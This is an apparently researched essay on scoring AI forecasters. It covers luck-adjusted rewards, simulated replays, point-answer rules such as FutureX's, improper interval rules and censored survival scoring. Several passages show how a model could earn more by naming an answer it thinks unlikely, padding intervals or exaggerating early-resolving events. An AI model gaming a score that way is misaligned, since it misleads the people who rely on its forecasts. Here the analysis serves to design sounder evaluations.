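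Imagining how events might have turned out differently can be useful. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow asked experts to estimate, for each day of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the chance that it would end violently. Experts who had first considered alternative outcomes thought that violence remained possible for longer. Considering alternatives could therefore correct the common tendency to see what happened as inevitable. But a scenario tends to seem more likely the more detail it contains. This gives an advantage to forecasters who can describe a near miss vividly, which language models can do easily.

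### Discounting luck with past cases

A more principled way to take luck out of a score is to compare the forecast with how often the event happened in similar situations, rather than asking a judge whether a particular failure was unlucky.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, tried this with American football games from the NFL. During a game, their model gave the probability that the team with the ball would win. They rewarded the model based on how often teams in similar situations had won in past games.

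If such teams won 70% of the time, the scores would look like this (lower is better):

| Forecast | Brier score if the team wins | Brier score if it loses | Squared distance from the 70% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0625 |

If the team wins, ordinary scoring rates the overconfident 95% forecast above the 70% forecast. Scoring against the win rate favours the 70% forecast whatever happens, so luck doesn't affect a forecaster's score. The scorer also fixes the method before the game, so there is nothing to argue about afterwards.

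This credit depends on how good a team's chances were when the model made its forecast, as measured by the win rate. Experts usually ask for credit based on how close the ending was. A team that loses on the last play and a team that loses by 30 points get the same credit here if they were in the same situation at the time of the forecast. Chances and closeness can differ greatly. For example, a law may fail by one vote even though it never had a chance, because the party leaders opposing it had more votes in reserve and didn't need them.

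A win rate is a much less noisy training target than a single result. Over 100 independent games, it has a hundredth of the variance. Singh and colleagues found that rewarding their model for actual results failed, partly because of this noise and partly because it made the model's written reasoning incoherent. They used the win rate to reduce the noise. To avoid the incoherence, they either had the model answer without written reasoning or prevented the reward from changing the reasoning.

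With direct answers, Singh and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market, and better calibrated than a leading model that had received no special training. But its overall Brier score was the same as those of the leading model and a simple table of win rates. The betting market scored slightly better, which the researchers attribute to live information about the game that the others didn't have.

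A historical win rate can be a poor target for a model that has information about the particular game. If the star quarterback has just been injured, the model may rightly put the team's chances at 50%. The table of past results still gives 70%, so the model would score better by ignoring the injury. Scoring a forecast against a market price has the same problem when the model knows something the traders don't.

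The table can also be less accurate than it looks. In *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024) invented a simplified version of football in which they knew the true chance of winning at every point. They then tested how well a statistical model could estimate that chance from recorded plays. The estimates were very uncertain. All the plays in a game share one final result, so 100 games with 150 plays each give 15,000 rows of data but only 100 results. Splitting the games by score, time and position on the field leaves even fewer results for each situation.

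### Replaying the world

A simulation can supply as many similar cases as a scorer wants. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) simulated worlds using two computer games and a disease model. They paused each world, gave language models a written report on its state, and asked what would happen next. Then they ran the world forward from that point up to 1,000 times, with different random events each time. If a disaster struck a city in 300 of 1,000 runs, its probability was about 30%, and they scored a forecast of p by (p − 0.3)².

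In such a world, "it almost happened" has a precise meaning, and a forecaster who blames luck can check the replays. A failed prediction was unlucky if it came true in 480 of the 1,000 replays, but not if it came true in only three.

The method is especially useful for rare events. Lee, Merrill and colleagues asked 940 questions about events that happened in at most 5% of the replays of one of the games, a city simulator. These events had an average probability of 1.5%, so only about 14 of them would have happened in a single run. All 24 language models overestimated them, giving them average probabilities of between 5% and 30%.

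In a strategy game about competing civilisations, the models did badly even on events of middling probability. The best model had an average squared error of 0.103, compared with 0.074 for a simple forecast based on how often similar events happened in other games. The models ran on the lowest reasoning settings where possible, so they might do better with more time to think. But bad luck doesn't explain the result, because the scores already average over the replays.

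Skill in these simulations may carry over to real forecasting. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with their scores on Metaculus' FutureEval. Much of this could be because more capable models do better at both. The correlation that remained after controlling for general capability was not clearly different from zero.

This doesn't settle the argument over the Soviet forecasts, because nobody can replay August 1991 and there are few similar coups to calculate a rate from. A judge's estimate that the hardliners had a 40% chance would itself be a forecast, and no outcome could show whether it was a good one.

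## Whether credit for closeness still rewards honest forecasts

The ranked probability score (RPS) gives credit for closeness, and forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting honestly. It can do both because the forecaster states a probability for every outcome. Many evaluations instead ask for a single answer, such as a month or a number, and give partial credit if it is close to the truth. Under such a rule, a model may score best by giving an answer it thinks is unlikely.

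Suppose a scorer asks a model in which month a law will pass, and gives 1 point for the right month and half a point for being one month off. By the model's estimate, parliament will either rush the law through in January or take until spring.

| Answer | Model's probability | Expected points, exact month only | Expected points with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 34% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| February | 0% | 0 | 0.32 |
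| March | 30% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| April | 6% | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| May | 30% | 0.30 | 0.33 |

April's expected score is 0.36, which is 0.06 for April itself plus half of the 60% probability on its two neighbours. The model therefore does best by naming April, even though it gives that month only a 6% chance. Even February, which it gives a 0% chance, has an expected score almost as high as January's.

"April" correctly answers which month will earn the most credit, so it isn't exactly a lie. But a reader will probably take it as the most likely month, and can't tell from it that the model gave January a 34% chance.

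### What a single answer stands for

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that asking for a forecast as a single number is an incomplete request unless the scorer either announces the formula beforehand or says which summary of the forecaster's beliefs to report. Under squared error, the best number to report is the mean of those beliefs, and under absolute error it is the median. In the example, the model would answer March under either formula. Other formulas would lead it to answer January or April from the same beliefs.

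A mismatch can make a skilled forecaster look worse than a useless one. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. One forecaster knew how the simulation worked and always reported the true mean, while a "pessimist" reported 0.05 every day. The pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the values were usually small and occasionally huge, which put the median far below the mean. When the skilled forecaster reported the median instead, the error fell to 0.86.

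The shape of the penalty matters as well. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, ask language models for a single date and use a penalty that rises with the number of days of error and levels off at 1:

penalty = 2 / (1 + e^(−α × error)) − 1

The constant α sets how quickly the penalty levels off as errors grow. With errors counted in months, α = 1 would make March the best answer in the example and α = 2 would make it January. If the penalty levels off too early, it also stops distinguishing bad answers from much worse ones. On the four date questions that all 16 models faced, 14 had an average penalty of 1.00. These were small, old models, so their answers may have been very far off.

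### What FutureX rewards

FutureX is a live benchmark that asks AI agents about events in the coming week. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The August 2025 version, *FutureX* (2025), gives four scoring formulas, none of which uses a probability. The last column below is worked out from these formulas.

| Type of answer | Score | Best report |
|---|---|---|
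| One option | 1 if right, otherwise 0 | The likeliest option |
| Several options | F1 score | Often a set that includes options the model thinks are probably wrong |
| Ranked list of k items | 1 if the whole order is right, otherwise 0.8 × the share of the k items named correctly | Mostly the items likeliest to make the list, in almost any order |
| Number | max(0, 1 − (error/σ)²) | The value with the most probability packed closely around it |

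The first rule rewards honest answers, but under it a model that is 51% sure gives the same answer as one that is 99% sure.

The F1 score is twice the number of correct options named, divided by the sum of the number of options named and the total number of correct options. One sample question of this type asks who will win the mountains jersey at the 2025 Tour de France, which only one rider can win. Suppose a model gives four riders chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Naming only the favourite scores 0.40 on average. Naming the top two scores two-thirds of a point if either wins, or 0.47 on average. The model therefore gets its best expected score by naming two winners, even though its forecast assumes there will be only one.

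Elsewhere, the same paper describes a different rule for these questions. Missing a correct option halves the score, and naming a wrong one reduces it to zero. Suppose option A has a 90% chance of being correct and option B, independently, has a 60% chance. Under F1, naming both scores 0.82 on average and naming only A scores 0.72. Under the other rule, naming both scores 0.54 and naming only A scores 0.63. With A at 90%, a model should name B under F1 if B's chance is above 45%, but under the other rule only if it is above 67%.

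For ranked lists, the expected score is 0.8 times the expected share of correct items, plus 0.2 times the chance of getting the whole order right. That chance is usually tiny for a top ten, so nearly all the expected credit comes from choosing the right items. The rule gives no credit for a nearly correct order, so a list with all the right items earns 0.8 whether two neighbours are swapped or the whole list is reversed.

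For numbers, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity over the past seven days, and an answer that is off by σ or more scores zero. Suppose a share trades at $100 with a σ of $2, and a model assigns a 60% chance to it staying there and a 40% chance to it falling to $80. Answering $100 scores 0.60 on average, while answering $92, the mean, scores zero in either case. The best answer would still be $100 if the possible fall were to $10, so the model has no incentive to report a difference that would matter a great deal to an investor.

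Questions that call for ranked lists or numbers make up the two hardest of FutureX's four levels, and those two levels account for 70% of the overall score. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, which is about forecasting probabilities, leaves both levels out of its main comparison.

### Asking for probabilities is not enough

A scorer might try to fix this by asking for a probability distribution. *FutureX-Pro* (2026), which extends the benchmark to finance, retail, public health and natural disasters, does this in some retail tasks, where an agent lists possible sales figures with a probability for each. For sales below 1,000, each figure earns credit that falls steadily as its error grows, reaching zero at 5%. The agent's score is the average of these credits, weighted by its stated probabilities.

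A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the agent does best by putting 100% on whichever figure has the highest expected credit. In the month example, a model would have an expected credit of 0.335 under this kind of rule if it reported its true probabilities, and 0.36 if it put everything on April.

*FutureX-Pro* reports that most models scored higher when they gave distributions than when they gave single figures, and concludes that the models are good at judging their own uncertainty. But the higher scores show only that some of the figures on a model's list were closer to the truth than its single guess. That could happen even if the probabilities were badly wrong, so the result doesn't support the conclusion.

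For lists such as the provinces affected by a disease, the benchmark gives 1 point for an exact match and 0.5 for any other overlap. An agent whose list has a 20% chance of matching exactly and a 70% chance of including at least one correct item would score 0.45 on average. If the question didn't limit the length of the list, the agent could normally guarantee 0.5 by naming every province.

### Free-text answers

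*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* shows how a scorer can ask for one answer and still reward honesty. Its training set has about 52,000 questions that language models wrote from news articles. A sample question made by the same method, but not used in training, asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model, OpenForecaster, gives a name and a probability q that the name is right. Its Brier-type score is

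1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, −q² if it is wrong

If the model believes that its answer has probability b of being right, it expects

b² − (q − b)²

The second term is zero when q = b, so an honest probability scores best. The first term is then largest for the likeliest answer. In the month example, January would earn 0.34² = 0.116 and April 0.06² = 0.004. The rule avoids the April problem by giving no credit for closeness.

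The researchers found that training on this score alone made the model explore less on hard questions, while training on accuracy alone hurt its calibration, so they combined the two. Adding the two scores gives an expected reward of b + b² − (q − b)², which is still highest when the model picks the likeliest answer and states an honest probability. The sum also gives the model more reason to look for a good guess on hard questions, where b² is tiny. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average from the Brier part alone, but 0.0525 from the sum.

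Free-text answers still need a grader, because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton." OpenForecaster's developers used a second language model to judge whether each answer meant the same thing as the known outcome. They used a small model, Qwen3-4B, during training and a larger one, Llama-4-Scout, for evaluation. The two graders agreed on about 97% of responses, and the developers found the grading accurate in at least 95% of the cases they checked by hand. They also cite an earlier study in which Llama-4-Scout agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

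An error rate of 5% would distort honest reports only slightly if the errors were random. If the grader wrongly rejected 5% of right answers and wrongly accepted 5% of wrong ones, a model that was 80% sure would do best to report 77%, and one that was 10% sure would report 14%. Agreement between the graders is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because two language models can make the same mistake. If their errors favoured a certain kind of answer, training could push the model towards it, even if the model never tried to persuade the grader.

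The questions suit this method because their answers are short and mostly names or places, and the developers removed numerical ones. Accepting close answers, such as a deputy prime minister for a prime minister, would bring back the April problem.

### An interval rule that gives up honesty on purpose

A forecast can also be an interval, such as "I am 90% sure that it happened between 1900 and 1910", which gives more information than a single number but less than a full distribution. A proper rule for intervals penalizes width and adds a larger penalty for each unit by which the truth falls outside the interval.

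Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, rejected this rule for an app that trains people to judge their own certainty. Under it, users could lose unlimited points on one question. They could also lose points when their interval contained the truth, or gain points when it didn't, which confused people in testing. Users who knew nothing and accurately reported this by giving a very wide interval received a huge penalty.

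Greenberg's "distance" rule scores an interval from L to U as follows when the true value x lies inside it:

score = 4M × (U − x)(x − L) / (U − L)² × 1 / (1 + s)

M is the maximum score, which Greenberg sets at 10, and s is the interval's width divided by a scale of 100. If x lies outside, let d be its distance from the nearest end, also divided by 100, and let β be the probability with which the interval should contain the truth. Then

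score = −2d / (1 − β) − s × d / (1 + d)

Greenberg concedes that this rule is not proper and lists what it gains in exchange:

- The score has a maximum, which only a perfect forecast can approach.
- A truth exactly on the edge of the interval scores zero.
- An extremely wide interval scores close to zero instead of incurring a huge loss.
- A tiny change in the interval never causes a jump in the score.
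- A truth near the middle earns more than one near the edge.

The app also caps losses at about 57 points and pads each interval slightly, so that a truth on the edge earns something.

The last gain on the list accounts for much of the reward for dishonest forecasts. Suppose a user is certain that an event happened between 1900 and 1910 and considers every moment in that decade equally likely. An honest 90% interval is nine years wide and earns 5.5 points on average. If the user instead labels 1895 to 1915 a 90% interval, despite being certain that it contains the truth, it earns 7.6, because the truth is sure to fall near the middle and the extra width lowers the score only slightly on a scale of 100. With the app's padding, the honest interval earns 6.0 and the wide one still earns 7.6.

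That may be a fair tradeoff in an app for people. Few users will work out which interval scores best, and the app also shows them how often their predictions come true, so they can notice that their intervals are too wide. It would be a poor tradeoff in training a language model, because thousands of updates would probably push the model toward the wider interval without anyone working it out.

### The dispute among honest rules

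Statisticians disagree about whether even proper rules for full distributions should reward closeness. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, argues for "local" rules, which score a forecast only on the probability it gave to what happened. With more than two possible outcomes, the log score is essentially the only proper local rule.

Suppose there are five ordered bins and the third one occurs. Forecast A gave 50% to the first bin and 50% to the third. Forecast B gave 60% to the second and 40% to the third. A gets the better log score because it gave the third bin more probability. B gets the better RPS because the rest of its probability was one bin away from the outcome, while the rest of A's was two bins away.

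Du objects that the RPS and its continuous version, the CRPS, can reward a forecaster for outcomes that the forecast ruled out. The model that split its probability evenly between 2% and 4% inflation had a CRPS of 0.5 when inflation was 3%, an outcome to which it gave zero probability. It would have scored no better if inflation had been 2%. Du shows that a forecast with two smooth peaks gets its best CRPS when the outcome lands at the median, even if the median lies between the peaks, where the forecast puts almost no probability. The log score would penalise that outcome very heavily.

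Measuring the outcome on a different scale can also change the ranking. Wind power depends on the cube of wind speed, so a forecast of one is also a forecast of the other. Du gives an example in which switching from speed to power reverses the CRPS ranking of two forecasts for speeds between about 11.5 and 11.9. The difference between their log scores stays the same. That difference is also easy to interpret. With base-2 logarithms, an average lead of 1 means that the leading forecaster typically gave the outcome twice the probability that the other did.

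These are good reasons to report the log score, and Du recommends only that evaluators always include it. The reasons don't show that closeness is worthless to people who use forecasts.

Credit for closeness can be useful in football betting. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (Wheatcroft, 2019) discusses an example from Constantinou and Fenton, who favour the RPS. One forecast gives a home win 57%, a draw 33% and an away win 10%. Another gives 60%, 20% and 20%. The home team wins, so the second forecast gets the better log score. But a gambler betting against an away win needed to know the chance of a home win or a draw, which the first forecast put at 90% and the second at 80%. The first forecast also gets a slightly better RPS.

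Wheatcroft replies that one result can't show which forecast was better, because that depends on the true probabilities. This is right, but it applies equally to the log score. Wheatcroft also ran two simulations in which the log score identified a perfect set of forecasts faster than the RPS or the Brier score did. This supports using the log score when one of the candidates is perfect, but real forecasters are all imperfect, and users want to know whose errors will do them the least harm.

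Those costs often depend on distance. Suppose the five bins represent demand for one to five crates of fruit at a shop, and the shop orders the number of crates that minimises its expected loss under the forecast. Demand turns out to be three.

| Measure | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.69 | −0.92 |
| Normalised RPS (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.09 |
| Loss if an unsold crate costs $2 and a missing one $1 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
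| Loss if an unsold crate costs $1 and a missing one $1.20 | $0 | $1.20 |

The first shop fears waste, so it orders one crate under A and two under B. The second shop mainly fears running out, so it orders three under A and two under B. Neither forecast is better for every shop. Across many shops whose costs of waste and of running out add up to $1, split in every possible proportion, the average loss is 25 cents with A and 18 cents with B. Each average is exactly half the forecast's RPS before normalisation, so the RPS measures the average loss of a particular mix of users.

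Du acknowledges that practical problems such as stock control may call for other rules, but says that someone who can write down the user's losses should use them directly instead of a scoring rule. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* likewise leaves it to the decision maker to choose the function that best captures the losses from inaccurate forecasts. But a public benchmark doesn't have one decision maker, so its designers have to guess the users' losses. Choosing the log score, which suits a gambler who bets on exact outcomes, is also a guess.

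### A test that could settle it

An experiment could test whether the log score or the ranked probability score (RPS) is better at identifying the models whose forecasts are most useful. Researchers would collect full probability distributions from many models on one set of questions and rank the models by each score. They would then give the same models' forecasts on later questions to people or programs with real choices to make, such as how much stock to order or how much currency to hedge, and rank the models by the total losses from those choices. The better score for those users would be the one whose ranking was closer to the ranking by losses.

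The choice of decisions could predetermine the result, since bets on exact outcomes would favour the log score and orders from shops with evenly spread costs would favour the RPS. The researchers would therefore have to take the decisions and their costs from actual users before seeing any forecasts. They would also need many questions, because the two rules often agree and can be told apart only by the models on which they disagree.

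Much of the necessary data already exists in the numerical forecasts that Metaculus scores with a log score and BTF-3 scores with the RPS. Researchers could rescore either set under the other rule without collecting new forecasts. They would have to add a record of how much each error would have harmed someone.

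## What leaving out unresolved predictions does to the scores

Every scoring rule needs an outcome, and at any given time many forecasting questions don't have one. Scorers usually count only the resolved questions and leave the others for later. This can put a reckless forecaster far ahead of an honest one for years, even under a proper scoring rule.

Suppose 100 questions each ask whether some event will happen within five years. Every event has a 30% chance, spread evenly over the period, so 6% falls in each year. One forecaster honestly says 30% every time, and another always says 90%. If each outcome occurs as often as expected, their Brier scores (lower is better) look like this:

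| Scoring date | Resolved Yes | Resolved No | Honest 30% | Always 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 6 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| After four years | 24 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| After five years | 30 | 70 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

A question that asks whether an event will happen by a certain date can resolve early only as Yes, unless the event becomes impossible. All 70 Noes therefore come at the deadline. After four years the ranking is still as wrong as it was after one, but it looks better supported because it rests on 24 questions instead of six.

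The direction of the bias depends on the question's wording. "Will the government last until 2030?" can resolve early only as No, so scoring before 2030 would favour a forecaster who always predicts collapse.

### Why a proper rule stops working

A proper rule gives honest forecasts the best expected score only if the scorer counts every outcome. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain what happens otherwise. Let g(y) be the true probability of outcome y, and let w(y) be the weight that the scorer gives to that outcome. The best report is then

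f(y) = w(y)g(y) / Σ w(z)g(z)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes z. After one year, the scorer in the example gives a weight of 1 to events that happened in the first year and 0 to everything else. The best report therefore puts 100% on the first year, although its true probability is 6%.

Lerch and colleagues also simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a forecaster who knew everything knowable in advance with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions. Across all outcomes, the well-informed forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12. The public may similarly overrate economists who predicted a financial crisis, since few people check how often they also predicted crises that never came.

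*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by stated probability and comparing that probability with the group's average outcome. This stops evaluators from picking out dramatic events, but it wouldn't help in the five-year example, because after one year every 30% forecast with a known outcome has resolved Yes.

### How much it matters in real data

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of the 30-year earthquake forecasts that the US Geological Survey published in 2008. In 2019, earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck the Ridgecrest area of California, where the forecast had given less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7. Anyone who looked only at earthquakes that had already happened would conclude that the forecast probabilities were too low, but most of the places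 that haven't had a large earthquake can't be counted as having avoided one until 2038.

Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew each one's exact probability. The forecasts seemed too low on every scoring date except the last, when all the deadlines had passed.

The effect also appeared in 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, which Lehmann collected in August 2024. Only 35 of the questions had deadlines after the collection date. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including these 35 questions raised the observed frequency of Yes for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. The shift is small, but it came from so few questions that a collection with more distant deadlines could have a much larger one. The bias can also make forecasters who overestimate how often things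 happen look better calibrated than they are. Metaculus corrects for it in its public track record.

Leaving out unresolved questions can also give away answers to AI models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* compares the problem to a visitor from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it must be Yes, because No couldn't be confirmed until 2040. In one published dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another, at least 10% were trivial for a model that knew all the questions had resolved by August 2024.

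A few such questions can noticeably change a score. If we add 100 one-year questions to the 100 five-year ones, again with a 30% chance each, 106 questions have resolved after one year. A model that always predicts 30% then gets a Brier score of 0.226, while one that predicts 30% on the one-year questions and 100% on the five-year ones gets 0.198.

The difficulty adjustment that Bastani and colleagues introduced on ForecastBench doesn't solve this. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. If the market price was also 30%, an early Yes gives the honest forecaster an adjusted score of zero and the 90% forecaster −0.48, so the exaggerated forecast keeps its whole lead. A benchmark that scores long questions as they resolve needs another safeguard against exaggeration.

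The prospect of early scores may also change what people forecast. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) found that systematic bias added about 0.011 to forecasters' Brier scores on events that could happen at any time, compared with 0.0023 on events with a fixed date. One explanation is that forecasters overstate the chance of an early Yes because they want good scores soon. Lehmann points out that removing questions afterwards can't fix this, because the forecasts have already changed.

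### Choosing questions by their closing date

In their 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues kept a test question only if its original closing date had passed by the time they built the dataset. This excluded any question due in 2030, even one that had already resolved Yes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* more generally recommends using only questions whose answer the evaluator could have confirmed by now, whichever answer was correct.

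This works because the closing date was fixed before anyone knew the outcome. Choosing questions by whether they have resolved doesn't give that protection. For example, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which studied errors shared by several language models, used 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between January 2019 and December 2025. Under that criterion alone, a question due in 2030 could be included only if it resolved early.

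Turtel and colleagues describe the closing-date rule as an extra precaution for the test set. A developer has reason to apply it to training questions too, because a model that trains on long-running questions only when they resolve early will learn that events with distant deadlines nearly always happen.

The rule does not correct bias in how people write the questions. When researchers generate past questions from news articles, they get more questions about things that happened, because newspapers rarely report that nothing happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a company that closes early in 2025. In 2024, someone could sensibly have asked a forecaster about the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, which turned out to be zero. But few journalists write about a company after it closes, so a system that works from news articles is unlikely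 to produce that question. On one dataset of this kind, even weak classifiers answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly by using such patterns.

The main drawback of the closing-date rule is delay. In the five-year example, it prevents the wrong ranking by giving no ranking until the deadline.

### What annulled questions remove

Scorers also leave out annulled questions, which can't be scored later. Bosse and colleagues estimate that these make up roughly 4% to 8% of the total. Besides the question annulled because of the US government shutdown, their expert annulled two others in the sample of 100 because the sources never published the necessary data.

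Their automated resolver annulled far fewer, only five of 1,499. It gave a Yes or No to two of the three questions in the expert's sample that should have been annulled. The three Gemini 3 Pro agents that did most of the resolving would have annulled none, because they tended to trust search snippets without checking whether the question's criteria allowed the source. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* adds that agents struggle to show that an obscure bureaucratic event did not happen, since finding no report of it is weak evidence. A low annulment rate can therefore mean that the questions were clear or that the resolver guessed.

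Annulments unrelated to the outcome only make the sample smaller. Other annulments also bias it, but the share of questions annulled limits how much. Suppose 30 of 100 questions would have resolved Yes and the scorer annuls eight. The share of Yes rises to 33% if all eight would have resolved No, and falls to 24% if all eight would have resolved Yes. Leaving out open questions biased the sample far more in the five-year example, where it raised the share of Yes from 30% to 100%.

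Annulling questions also removes some of the most surprising cases. A model that foresaw that the shutdown would happen and stop the data gets no credit for that if the question is annulled. Turtel and colleagues also excluded questions without an unambiguous answer when they compared reward rules, so their results apply only to questions that turned out to have clear answers.

### Counting "not yet" as an outcome

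A scorer can avoid both the bias and the long wait by using the fact that an event hasn't happened yet. Medical statisticians do this with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They know only that such a patient will die sometime after the study, and they call the outcome censored.

For this method, the forecaster has to spread its probability over possible dates, with some left for "never". Let f(t) be the probability it gave to date t, and F(τ) the total it gave to all dates up to the evaluation date τ. The censored log score, for which higher is better, is

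ln f(t) if the event happened on date t, no later than τ

ln(1 − F(τ)) if the event has not happened by τ

Return to the 100 questions, counting dates in whole years, and suppose that the 90% forecaster also spread its probability evenly, at 18% a year. After one year, the scores are:

| Forecaster | Score if the event happened (6% of cases) | Score if not yet (94% of cases) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
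| Honest, 6% a year | −2.81 | −0.062 | −0.227 |
| Exaggerated, 18% a year | −1.71 | −0.198 | −0.289 |

The exaggerated forecast still does better on the six events that happened, but it does slightly worse on each of the 94 that haven't, and these losses add up to about twice the gain. If the 100 events are independent, the honest forecaster leads after one year about 98% of the time. The honest forecaster would be less likely to lead if a single cause, such as unexpectedly fast progress in AI, could make many of the events happen early.

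The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) has a similar version. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, stop adding up the squared errors at the evaluation date:

∫ (F(s) − 1{t ≤ s})² ds, from 0 to τ

The scorer knows whether the event had happened by each time s up to τ, so the scorer can compute the formula without using a date that is still in the future.

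Neither formula works on a forecast of "30% within five years" that doesn't show how the probability is spread over those years. Lehmann suggests that a scorer who can't wait could assume a constant yearly risk, but thinks it's better to ask for the distribution from the start. Assuming a constant risk would make a forecaster that expected the event in the fifth year lose points in the first year for a risk it never predicted.

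Sometimes people want a single date instead of a distribution. Taggart and colleagues prove that a scorer can evaluate medians early but not means. Suppose two forecasters agree on everything up to 2030, but one puts the remaining 40% probability on 2031 and the other puts it on 2060. Their medians are the same, but their means are almost 12 years apart, and nothing that happens by 2030 can show which mean is better.

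### Which adapted rules are proper

Some plausible adaptations still reward dishonest forecasts. The survival-CRPS, which researchers proposed for medical forecasts, uses the full CRPS if the event has happened and stops at the evaluation date if it hasn't. Taggart and colleagues tested this rule and others on simulated failure times for 10,000 products. Two of their forecasters had the same information, but one used it correctly while the other predicted failures too early. Lower is better throughout:

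| Scoring method | Correct forecaster | Forecaster who predicts failures too early |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, only products that failed within four months | 0.315 | 0.237 |
| Survival-CRPS after two months | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| CRPS stopped at six months | 0.232 | 0.275 |
| Censored log score after six months, with the sign reversed | 0.546 | 0.711 |
| Full CRPS once every product has failed | 0.495 | 0.576 |

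The first two methods put the wrong forecaster ahead. After six months, the stopped CRPS and the censored log score match the final ranking. Taggart and colleagues call these two rules strictly locally proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe for every date up to the evaluation date.

Earlier results came with more conditions. In *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) studied the censored log score and a Brier score that gives extra weight to some cases to make up for those that drop out of observation. They proved that both are strictly proper if dropping out is independent of the event's date and every event eventually happens. Both can become improper if some events never happen and observation of some cases never formally ends.

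For the Brier version, they give the best report exactly. Let S be the true probability that the event hasn't happened by the evaluation date, G the probability that a case is still under observation then, and ε the probability that a case never has either an event or a recorded end of observation. The best report for "not yet" is

(S − ε/G) / (1 − ε/G)

In the five-year example, S is 0.94 after one year. If nobody records an end of observation, G is 1 and ε is 0.7, so the best report is 80%, which gives the event a 20% chance in the first year instead of 6%. That would be correct only if every event were certain to happen within the five years.

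In this example, the flaw arises because Zobolas and colleagues' formula for the expected loss includes only cases with a recorded time, so it omits the 70 events that never happen. They describe the flaw as intrinsic to the Brier score, but a scorer can prevent it by recording every open question as "not yet" on the evaluation date. Taggart and colleagues' method does this and also allows for events that never happen.

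*Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) proves that censored versions of the log score, the Brier score, the ranked probability score and a quantile score are proper if the scorer knows certain weights. The weights matter when forecasts use bins, such as months, and observation stops partway through one. The scorer then has to know how likely the event was to fall in the rest of that month, which depends on the true probabilities the forecaster is trying to estimate. For the log score, the scorer can avoid this problem by choosing an evaluation date on which a bin ends.

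If the weights come from the forecast itself, a wrong forecast can score better than the true distribution. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) tested such weights in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, using four simulated settings, each with five forecasts, one of which was the true distribution. With these weights, the log score ranked the true distribution second in three settings, and the ranked probability score ranked it last in one. Their method, which applies the same cut-off to the forecast and the outcome before scoring, ranked it first in all four.

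Jonkers and colleagues prove that their method is proper if the date observation ends is independent of the date of the event, given the information available to the forecaster. This condition can easily fail in medicine, for example if patients leave a trial because they are getting worse. AI evaluators can usually meet it by setting one evaluation date for everyone, but annulments can still violate it. If a platform annuls questions about a merger whenever talks collapse, it removes the mergers that were least likely to happen, and treating these questions as censored on the day of annulment wouldn't correct the bias.

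### What "I will be proven right later" can earn

Under the censored log score, a forecaster who says this gets credit for any probability it put on later dates. It can't recover the probability it put on dates that have passed. Suppose three models forecast when parliament will pass a law, and the law is still pending when June ends:

| Probability of June or earlier, July, and later or never | Score on 1 July | Score if it passes in July | Score if still pending on 1 August |
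|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | −1.20 | −1.61 | −2.30 |
| 70%, 3%, 27% | −1.20 | −3.51 | −1.31 |
| 30%, 50%, 20% | −0.36 | −0.69 | −1.61 |

On 1 July, the first two models have the same score as any forecaster who said "70% by 30 June" and was wrong. If the law passes in July, the first model's score is

ln 0.20 = ln 0.30 + ln(0.20/0.30) = −1.20 − 0.41

The −1.20 comes from putting 70% on dates that have passed, and no later event can reduce it. The −0.41 depends on how the model divided the other 30%. It put two-thirds of that on July, so it loses little more. The second model put only a tenth of its remaining probability on July and loses another 2.30. The third model, which had favored July from the start, lost only 0.36 while the question was unresolved.

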